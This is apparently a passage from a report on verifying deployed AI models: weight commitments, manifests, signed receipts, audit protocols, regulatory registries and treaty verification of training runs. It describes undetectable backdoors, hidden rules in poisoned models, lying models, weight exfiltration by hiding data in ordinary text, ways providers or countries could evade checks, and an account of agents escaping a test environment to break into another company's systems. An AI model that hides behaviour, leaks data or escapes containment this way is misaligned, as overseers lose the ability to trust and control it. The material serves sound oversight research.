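The misrouted Claude requests are the strongest argument for a manifest. If each answer had carried the hash of its server's configuration, an app could have automatically flagged short questions answered by long-context servers. But a single manifest listing both kinds of server would have matched every time. According to Anthropic, misrouting on Amazon's platform peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if every misrouted answer had been obviously wrong, a tester running behavioural tests there would have needed about 1,660 requests for a 95% chance of seeing one.

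A manifest would have recorded the changes behind the other two Claude bugs. Anthropic deployed both changes on purpose and didn't know they were harmful, so it would have hashed the new versions, logged them, and served faulty answers with valid receipts. The missing-token fault was already in the compiler before new sampling code exposed it, so the compiler's hash might not have changed. Anthropic's engineers found that the same operation gave correct results on ordinary processors, and a routine comparison with those results could have caught the fault. The stray characters were easier to test for, and Anthropic now checks for them before each deployment.

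Kimi K2's broken tool calls show that a service can be faulty even when every entry in its manifest is correct. The manifest would have listed the official chat template and a standard version of vLLM, and both hashes would have matched the published files. The fault was in how the two worked together, so an auditor has to test the complete system as well as check each part.

An accurate record of a faulty component is still useful afterwards because it is dated. Anthropic admits that it lacked a clear way to connect users' complaints to its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it didn't immediately suspect that day's load-balancing change. If a public log had existed and its manifest had included the load balancer's settings, users could have compared the dates themselves.

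In the Codex case, OpenAI had declared the policy, so the manifest could have listed GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.2 and the rule for choosing between them. The receipt would then have shown the user which model had answered. OpenAI already showed the model's name in its API logs, but a signed receipt would have let the user prove it to someone else. Outside testers would probably not have noticed the switch, because OpenAI was applying its safety checks mostly to whole accounts at the time, and a tester whose account had raised no suspicion would have kept getting GPT-5.3-Codex.

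### Updates, secrets and routers

Large providers change their software often, and they need several manifests at once because each type of chip needs its own compiled programs. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude on chips made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. Even a repair can change a model's answers. When Anthropic replaced its faulty token selection with an exact method, it warned that slightly different tokens might now qualify, and that a few users might want to adjust their settings. An auditor could let the insurer log a security repair and install it immediately, but require advance approval for a new system prompt or routing rule, because these give the insurer more opportunity to tilt decisions in its own favour.

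Some entries also have to stay secret. If the insurer published its fraud filter, fraudsters would study it. The insurer can instead hash each entry with a separate salt and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, which lets it show the temperature to the customer and the filter only to the auditor. Anyone who can read the log could still see when the filter had changed, but not how.

A shared manifest can't list a single value for a setting that differs between users. If the provider gave each customer a separate manifest, customers could no longer compare hashes to check whether it was singling someone out. The manifest can instead state the permitted range, such as a temperature between 0 and 1, and the receipt can record the value used. Apple's system already has a place for such values, since the device includes the desired model and its settings in the encrypted request.

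Routers leave the provider the most room for abuse. The insurer could commit to two models, get both audited, and send claims above $5,000 to the one that denies more often, and every hash would still match. The auditor would have to read the routing rule and test each model on the claims the rule sends to it. The customer would also need evidence that the router had followed the rule for her claim. Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* describes an attested router, which could provide that evidence if the signed record included the routing rule and the facts it used.

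## What a commitment cannot show about weights nobody has inspected

Even if every decision comes with evidence that the committed weights and settings produced it, the customer learns only that the insurer kept using the same model, which may have been bad from the start. If the insurer commits to three weights of zero, every claim scores 0 points and is denied, and the insurer can still prove that the committed weights produced each denial.

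Nobody can tell a good model's commitment from a bad one's by looking at it. The hash of the three zeros looks as meaningless as ba7816bf…. A commitment to random numbers is as valid as a commitment to weights that took a year to train. The insurer could even publish 64 characters typed at random, and others would find out only when it had to open the commitment or prove something about the contents.

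The customer can therefore learn about the model's quality only from someone's examination of it. The commitment lets her apply the findings to the model used to judge her claim, but those findings are only as good as the examination.

### What different kinds of access add

An auditor with query access sends in claims and reads the decisions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. Queries are enough for the toy model, since there are only eight possible claims and eight queries reveal every decision it can make. With a language model, the auditor has to generalise from a tiny share of the possible inputs.

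How much an auditor can learn from queries depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how many queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see. One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average decisions for two groups. If an insurer approves 80% of men's claims and 70% of women's, the gap is 10 percentage points. For all but the smallest auditors, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 points, while seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3, as one would expect, since the gap depends only on the model's decisions.

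In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's decision on a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Auditors who saw only the decisions did no better than chance at spotting this. A zero-knowledge proof with each answer solves this problem without revealing any internals, because it shows that the answer came from running the committed weights on the auditor's input.

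South and colleagues propose that developers prove their benchmark results in zero knowledge. Such a proof gives the same certainty about a whole set of scores, but the auditor still learns only how the model did on those questions.

An auditor who has the weights can run as many tests as it can afford without the provider seeing them, and can study the activations too. In Goyal and colleagues' last task, the auditors had to recognise when one of four open language models was lying. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their average scores were roughly:

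| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Activations from one layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer therefore raised the auditors' scores slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts did. But even with full access and all the transcripts, the auditors averaged 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not trained on, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had. Other methods might do better with the same access, so these scores are a minimum for what auditors could achieve with it.

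Evidence is mixed on how much access to the weights helps an auditor. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra audited small medical prediction networks for relationships that researchers had planted in them. With a calculation tool, it found the planted relationship in all 39 runs that had one, and it did as well from predictions alone as with the weights. The largest of these networks had 38,401 weights, so the result may not hold for a model with billions.

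The people with the most access are also rarely independent. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a company's own staff may have full access, while outside researchers often have to rely on queries. The insurer's customer would then get the best-informed findings from the company she distrusts.

### Committing before the test

A valid proof of good test results can still mislead. In experiments by Luck and colleagues, a model certified at over 99% accuracy on audit data known to the provider scored under 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. The proof was valid, but it established only that the committed model did well on the audit data.

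Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for auditing models in private and found six at least partly vulnerable to this problem. Three of the six don't describe their procedure fully enough for a firm verdict, but they suggest testing on public data, which a provider could study before committing. The three resistant schemes still certify only the cases they check, with no formal guarantee about new ones. According to the paper, ordinary practice is no safer, because a company auditing another's model typically discloses the test data to the provider, and nothing makes the provider finalise the model first.

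The remedy is a protocol that Luck and colleagues call commit-sample-prove:

1. The insurer commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws n new claims at random and sends them to the insurer.
3. The insurer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model makes few enough errors on these claims.

Let ℓ be the model's true error rate, the share of all such claims that it gets wrong, and ℓ̂ its error rate on the n claims in the sample. If the auditor draws the claims independently of the model, then for any margin δ,

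Pr[|ℓ̂ − ℓ| > δ] ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t = 5% and allows a margin of δ = 2 percentage points. It passes the model if the error rate in the sample is 7% or less. With 10,000 claims, the right-hand side is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less will almost certainly pass, and one above 9% will almost certainly fail. A model in between could pass or fail. Halving the margin to one point requires 40,000 claims, four times as many.

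The formula is valid only if the insurer commits to a model before it sees the claims. If it sees them first, its choice of model can depend on them, and ℓ̂ may then provide very little information about other claims, however large n is.

Large samples take a lot of work because the auditor has to know the right decision for each claim, and the insurer has to prove the result for all of them. At the speeds South and colleagues measured, 10,000 separate proofs would take about 17 minutes for a simple regression and 322 days for one-token answers from their small language model.

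The auditor also can't reuse the claims, because the insurer has seen them by the end of the audit and could prepare its next model for them. Luck and colleagues suggest gathering fresh data regularly, auditing continuously on real customers' requests, or hiding the test data with secure multiparty computation, which lets two parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. Running the test inside a TEE, as in *Attestable Audits*, can also hide the test data.

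The auditor should also limit failed attempts. At the error rate above, if an insurer submitted 100 different bad models, each tested on fresh claims, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 6.5%. The auditor should therefore record every commitment it tests, including those that fail.

Even a properly run test covers only the kinds of claims the auditor sampled. If the insurer starts selling flood cover, the result doesn't apply to flood claims. The result is also an average, so it can hide rare errors. If the model wrongly denies a type of claim that makes up one in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 claims has a 37% chance of containing none of that type, and one such error would hardly change the average.

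The auditor has no test cases to sample for some properties, such as whether the training method protected the privacy of the people in the training data. Luck and colleagues leave open how to certify such properties securely.

### Hidden behaviour

A developer may also hide rare behaviour on purpose. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detection model from a company. The model is 90% accurate, but it always clears the people on the company's secret list.

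*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain hidden behaviour that no feasible amount of testing can find, and that in certain settings even full access to the weights doesn't help. Later research has found ways round this result in special cases.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a user can sometimes remove hidden behaviour without finding it. They illustrate this with a program that should add numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To work out 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 30, and has the program compute 7 + 30 and 5 − 30. If it returns 37 and −25, the user has it add those and gets 12. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common result.

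The same approach works for a model if the correct answers nearly follow a simple pattern, such as a linear formula. The toy model's scores do, but the right answers to a language model's prompts follow no known pattern of this kind. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) also proves that defence is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that nobody can work out how it operates.

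The most recent reply concerns behaviour that an attacker plants only through the labels of training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender can reconstruct the hidden rule from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The defender can learn the rule by running the same training that the attacker used to install it. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory.

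This is more useful to a company worried about outsiders tampering with its training data than to the insurer's customer. The insurer controls the whole training process and can set the weights directly, a case Kaneko's proof doesn't cover. The defender also needs examples that trigger the behaviour, which an auditor who doesn't suspect it is unlikely to have.

### Other copies and the origin of the weights

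A commitment identifies a model but doesn't show how many copies exist. If the insurer copies its weight file to a second data centre, or a thief copies it to a laptop, the hash stays the same and the published record doesn't change. The insurer might also have a second model it never committed to. Attaching evidence to every answer that the committed model produced it would stop the insurer from using the second model on customers who check, but the insurer could still use it on customers who don't, or for internal work that no customer sees.

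Cryptography applied to the declared weights cannot rule this out, because the undeclared model is not part of the calculation. An inspector would need evidence about the insurer's computers and what they had been doing. The same problem would arise on a larger scale if countries declared their models under a treaty.

A commitment also does not show where the weights came from. The insurer could commit to a model it had stolen from a competitor or trained on customers' private medical records, and the commitment would be just as binding. A trusted timestamp would show that the weights existed by a certain date, but not who trained them. A proof of training, such as the one by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, would trace the weights to a committed set of data, but would not show where that data came from.

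### Why commit before anyone has looked

There is still a good case for committing to weights that nobody has examined. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) discusses how to investigate an AI system after something has gone wrong. In its main example, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. By the time the regulator investigates, the provider has updated the model. The regulator has transcripts and a reported version name, but it can't check whether the model it is testing gave the advice.

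They conclude that investigators lack "model version attestation", a timestamped and verifiable link between an observed behaviour and the model, settings and documents that produced it. A commitment and a signed receipt supply much of that link, but only if they exist before the incident. If the provider hashes its weights only after a complaint arrives, it can choose which weights to hash.

Outside investigators may get little access to a model. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. A commitment would not have given them access to the model, but if OpenAI had published one beforehand, a later inquiry with more access could at least confirm that it had received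 the right weights.

The provider must also keep the weights, because nobody can examine a model from its hash alone. A 140 GB model fits on an ordinary hard drive, so lack of storage is a poor excuse for losing the weights. If the provider fails to produce them, the rules should count that against it, as with a missing trace.

An inspection can still be useful years later. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues tested did poorly on unfamiliar lies, but auditors may have better ones by 2030. If the insurer has kept its 2026 weights, an auditor could examine them then, and the findings would apply to every decision with a receipt for those weights. Our customer could use the findings in an appeal if the deadline had not passed.

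Until then, the commitment lets people combine their evidence. A business that has used a private model on Tinfoil's servers for six months can rely on its own experience as long as the root stays the same. Several auditors can also pool their results, whereas without a commitment they might have tested different models. At the error rate used above, one test of 1,000 claims has a margin of about 6.3 percentage points, and ten such tests of the same model together have a margin of 2.

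Committing early also stops the insurer from later claiming it used different weights. When our customer complains, an insurer without a commitment can produce the fair weights 97, 98, 99 and blame the denial on a clerical error. If her receipt contains a commitment to 97, 98, 90, the insurer can't open that commitment to the fair weights.

This protection fails if the insurer can make unlimited commitments. It could publish hiding commitments to 100 different models in January, then open whichever one suited it best in June. Until then, nobody could tell that the commitments were to different models, or which model the insurer was using. The insurer should therefore have to register one current commitment for each service in a public log and name it in every receipt.

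## Committed models in regulation and international verification

A public log of commitments needs someone to run it, and someone has to make the insurer take part. A regulator could do both.

### How a registry of audited models could work

A regulator could combine the methods described so far in four steps:

1. While it has the weights, the auditor computes the commitment. It signs a single document containing the commitment, the hash of the deployment manifest, the tests it ran and what it found.
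2. A registry enters the document in an append-only log, with the date and the name of the service it covers.
3. The provider names the registry entry in every receipt. It backs this up with attestation, proofs or answers to random challenges.
4. When the provider changes the model, it opens a new entry that points to the old one and explains how it made the new version. The registry lists the new version as unaudited until the auditor signs it.

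The auditor should sign the commitment and the findings together, because otherwise the insurer could attach a good report to another model's hash.

Suppose the insurer's model is entry 41. In June the insurer converts it to 8 bits, opens entry 58 for the new copy and starts using it. The auditor signs that entry a week later. A customer whose claim is processed during that week can see from her receipt that the insurer used an unaudited copy, and she can ask the insurer to run the claim again on the version in entry 41.

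Schnabl and colleagues have already built a prototype that publishes a model's hash with its audit result. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit. The record would also reveal accidental errors, such as a company deploying the wrong version or mixing up two audit results.

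Someone also has to keep the weights in case of a dispute. An insurer with the only copy could delete it to hide evidence, and a regulator with a copy of every company's weights would be an attractive target for thieves. A compromise is to leave an encrypted copy with an independent storage company and split the key into three shares, for the insurer, the regulator and a court, so that any two together can open the file. The auditor should encrypt the file, because the insurer could otherwise deposit random numbers and nobody would notice until the dispute. Once the file is open, anyone involved can hash it and compare the result with the registry.

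### What current laws identify

None of the four laws in this table requires a hash of the weights or any other commitment to them.

| Law | Main requirement | What the records identify |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 | the developer, the auditors and the kind of information they reviewed |
| California AB 1405 | registration of AI auditors from 2029 | each auditor, by a unique number |
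| California SB 813 | rules for approving verification organisations by 2028 | the organisation and its methods |
| EU AI Act | documents for general-purpose models, registration of many high-risk systems | the model or system, by name and description |

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, now impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026.

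The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover our insurer's claims model. The auditor checks whether the company has met the act's requirements, such as publishing and following a safety framework. A company could pass without the auditor examining any model's weights.

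The developer must also publish a report on each new or "substantially modified" model, with its release date, languages and intended uses. But the developer sets out in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. It could therefore convert a model's weights to 4 bits, decide that the change was minor and publish nothing, even though some 4-bit copies refuse far fewer harmful requests than their originals.

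An auditor could still include hashes voluntarily, since its report must describe the information it reviewed. But the act lets the developer require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. A developer could use these restrictions to stop the auditor from recording a 64-character hash. The legislature could fix this by adding one sentence that entitles the auditor to record and publish a hash of each model it examines.

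The developer must keep the full audit report while a model is deployed and for five years afterward, but the act has no similar rule for the weights. An investigator in 2032 might therefore have the report but no model to compare it with. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them.

California passed its two laws on 9 September 2026. Under the first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered AI auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor must sign and date its report, state what it could not examine, and keep the supporting documents for at least 10 years. Those documents could easily include a hash of the model's weights. But as the law stands, Californians may be unable to find out which weights a report concerned, although they will be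 able to find out who signed it.

The second law doesn't require audits, and the Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote it, calls it a voluntary framework. A state agency will set criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This gives companies a practical reason to use commitments, because a company that relies on its audit in court can expect the other side to ask whether the audited model was the one that caused the harm. The agency could also include commitments in its criteria without a new law.

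The EU comes closest to asking for an exact identifier. When companies register a high-risk system under the AI Act, they must give its trade name and any further reference needed to trace it. A hash would work well, but a version number would apparently be enough. For general-purpose models, the developer's documents must describe the architecture and the number of parameters, which are the same for the insurer's fair and stingy weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from these developers, fine them and evaluate their models, so it can ask for a hash in a particular case. If it evaluates a model through an API without asking for one, it has the same problem as any other outside tester.

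Regulators also take the amount of computing on trust. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the UK and found that all of them relied on figures reported by the companies, with no independent technical way to check them.

### How one country could check another's models

A regulator can fine a company that refuses to open a commitment, but countries have no such power over each other. An agreement between them would have to let each check the other's declarations without learning its secrets.

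Suppose countries A and B agree to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations and to leave instructions for making biological weapons out of the training data. B could check one of A's runs like this:

1. A declares its data centres, its chips and the run. It gives B hiding commitments to the training program, the data and the starting weights.
2. During the run, A saves the weights at regular intervals and sends B a commitment to each snapshot. The snapshots themselves stay in A.
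3. B picks some of the intervals at random.
4. For each one, A brings encrypted copies of the snapshot and the training data to a facility that both countries trust. Computers there check the copies against the commitments, search the data for banned material and repeat that part of the training. They report only whether the data was clean and whether the result matched the next snapshot.
5. B adds up the computing in all of A's declared jobs and compares the total with what A's chips could have done.

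In the last step, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If A's declared jobs account for 6.5 million, A has to explain what the chips were doing for the other 700,000.

The procedure for a deployed model is similar. Party A commits to the weights and to a record of requests and answers. Party B picks some of the entries, and the facility reruns those requests with the committed weights.

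Most of these steps go back to a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. Earlier, Jia and colleagues had suggested that a developer could prove it had trained a model by saving snapshots during training, which others could check by repeating parts of the run. As Ansari describes Shavit's version, firmware on the chips would save and hash the snapshots, and inspectors would collect the records from a sample of chips. Taking the records from chips makes it harder for A to fake a training run. As with random audits of answers, a few hundred checks would probably expose a forbidden run that used 1% of A's declared chips.

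Shavit suggested a jointly trusted computing cluster because zero-knowledge proofs were too inefficient for large training runs. Later reports mostly agree. A review by Baker and colleagues estimated that the proofs would add roughly 500,000 times the computation of the training itself. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring AI hardware and placed proof of training in the third of four categories, which covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

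### Chips, network taps and re-computation

Designers of these schemes disagree mainly about where B should get evidence that A can't fake.

In a design called FlexHEG, verifiers could get evidence from a second processor that sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case and monitors everything that goes in and out. It could count operations and record hashes of the training data, and if someone opened the case, it would wipe its keys or permanently disable the chip. Nobody has built one for this purpose. Ansari cites one estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough data centres to have the new chips.

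*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) estimates that specialised chips are six to ten years away and proposes monitoring network cables instead. Large training runs use thousands of chips in many machines, which constantly exchange intermediate results. An inspector would attach a device called a tap to the connections between machines, and the tap would hash the traffic as it passed.

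Before training, the developer publishes

h = H(H(architecture and training procedure) ‖ root of the data ‖ root of the starting weights)

During training, the developer also commits to six sets of internal values per layer at every step. The inspector then picks a step, and the developer loads the weights it saved for that step, reruns it on its own machines and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the results match both its commitments and the traffic hashed by the tap. The proof recomputes only randomly chosen entries, each from one row of inputs and one column of weights, rather than the whole calculation. The weights never leave the developer, and nobody has to build a shared facility.

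The tap is necessary because the developer produces all the other evidence. Without the tap, country A could make up a consistent set of commitments for an imaginary training run and use its chips for something else.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million budget. Most of the added cost comes from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, so that a re-run matches the original exactly. In their tests on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs, this slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2%. The estimate excludes the work of producing the proofs, so it isn't directly comparable to the figure of 500,000, which was for proving the training itself.

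The estimate also assumes a fairly simple way of dividing the model among machines. Another common method splits individual layers between GPUs, and with that method the existing software for fixed-order addition loses 64 to 89% of the connection's speed. The proposed solution is to write new software that avoids this loss.

The developer also has to save a lot of data. Each snapshot of the 405-billion-weight model takes up 810 GB, so saving 100 steps takes 81 TB, which is manageable for a large data centre. Saving every step of a million-step run would take 810,000 TB, so an inspector who wants to check an old step would depend on the developer to recreate it exactly from an earlier snapshot.

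Re-computation needs neither new chips nor taps, provided that both countries trust the computers that do it. The best-tested version checks a model's answers rather than its training. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a separate server checks the answers with the shared-seed method Token-DiFR. Checking a finished text takes less work than generating it, so this server can use simpler and more secure equipment than the servers that generate the answers. The researchers tested the method on four models with 3 to 30 billion weights. They designed it to help a company detect weight theft on its own servers, but a treaty facility could work in much the same way.

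### Secrets and foreign hardware

A will worry first that B could use the checks to steal A's models. If the shared facility returns only a yes or a no, the results of 1,000 checks reveal at most 1,000 bits, while a 140 GB model contains about 1.1 trillion bits. The greater danger is that someone smuggles data out another way, for example by hiding it in ordinary-looking text.

Rinberg and colleagues measured how far their method would limit this kind of smuggling. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could hide data in less than 0.5% of the outgoing information without being detected, with a false alarm rate below 1%. They calculate that stealing a 1 TB model through a busy server would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The method wouldn't help if someone had built the model to reveal its own weights, because a re-run would reveal them too. The traffic a network tap reads also includes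 A's secret intermediate values, so A would want to inspect the device and control everything that leaves it.

B may not trust A's chips, and both countries may distrust the chips' manufacturer. An attestation report signed with NVIDIA's keys may be good enough for the insurer's customer. A government has more reason to doubt it if a rival could pressure the manufacturer or build its own chips. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, add that current GPUs have no trustworthy record of their own use. Even on an H100, whoever controls the machine can reset or forge the counters.

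Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make the same objection to relying on a few companies' chips, but the easier version of their own system also has this weakness. That version replaces the inspector's tap with a network card that signs its own reports, so B would have to trust the card's manufacturer. They accept that it is weaker and intend it for use until inspectors can install physical taps everywhere.

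Ansari argues that the equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, works on this principle. This makes sense for a sealed case or a cable, which inspectors can examine months later. It protects secrets less well, because A can't undo a leak of its weights after finding a broken seal.

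### Undeclared computing

Commitments cover only the runs that A declares, so B also has to look for hidden ones. Ansari lists several ways to do this. Power meters and infrared images can reveal a large data centre, and a registry could follow every advanced chip from the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made chips at the most advanced sizes, so such a registry is feasible for now. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic was right 95% of the time in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

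Monfared and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a known chip is idle. The inspector sends it a new puzzle, such as multiplying two large random matrices, and measures how long the answer takes. If the operator is secretly using the chip for something else, the answer should arrive late. The method doesn't rely on the chip's own records, so it can work even if the operator controls both the chip and the computer around it. But the researchers describe the results as indications rather than proof, and some of the puzzles use considerable power. The inspector also can't tell from a late answer what the chip was doing.

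None of this helps with chips that B doesn't know exist. Hidden training runs are also becoming easier to spread across distant sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights using computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards, but a country that trained this way would not need one large building that a satellite could spot.

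### Constant updates

Companies may change their models too often for inspectors to keep up. Committing to each new version is easier than checking it, since hashing even a very large model takes only minutes. A could treat each update as another short training run, whose starting weights must have the same commitment as the previous version's final weights. The versions would then form a chain from the first training run to the model in use, and B could choose any update to check.

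In theory, this works for updates that use a fixed set of data. But much current training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from their scores, so A can't commit to all the data in advance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. Their design also doesn't yet cover training across several data centres or training mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their weights for each token.

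### What exists and what is still a proposal

| Method | Already built or tested | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | nuclear inspectors do it routinely | rules and staff for AI data centres |
| Evidence from chips | commercial TEEs, tested with up to eight GPUs | sealed usage meters, attestation that can withstand a government |
| Network taps | fixed-order training on eight GPUs | the complete system, with 13 open problems |
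| Re-running training | small research demonstrations | a jointly trusted facility for large models |
| Re-running answers | tests on models with 3 to 30 billion weights | use between countries that distrust each other |
| Timing puzzles | laboratory measurements on GPUs | use in real inspections |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable proof of concept for the taps in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. That seems optimistic, because the timetable depends on solving the open problems and the team has not yet tested the complete system at any size.

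They also argue that the technology must exist before countries negotiate, since agreements without verification tend to be empty promises. Their example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 and still has no verification system. But some of their other examples suggest that countries can start with weaker verification. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, began in 1987 with countries reporting their own figures and added a procedure for violations in 1992. The IAEA added environmental sampling only in 1997, decades after its inspections began.

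Countries could likewise begin without new hardware by declaring their largest training runs and exchanging hiding commitments to the weights and data. If they also kept the underlying files, inspectors could check the 2026 runs once both sides had a facility they trusted. Without independent evidence from that time, such as a tap's records, a country could still have committed to a run that never took place, but it could not swap in more acceptable weights after the inspectors arrived.
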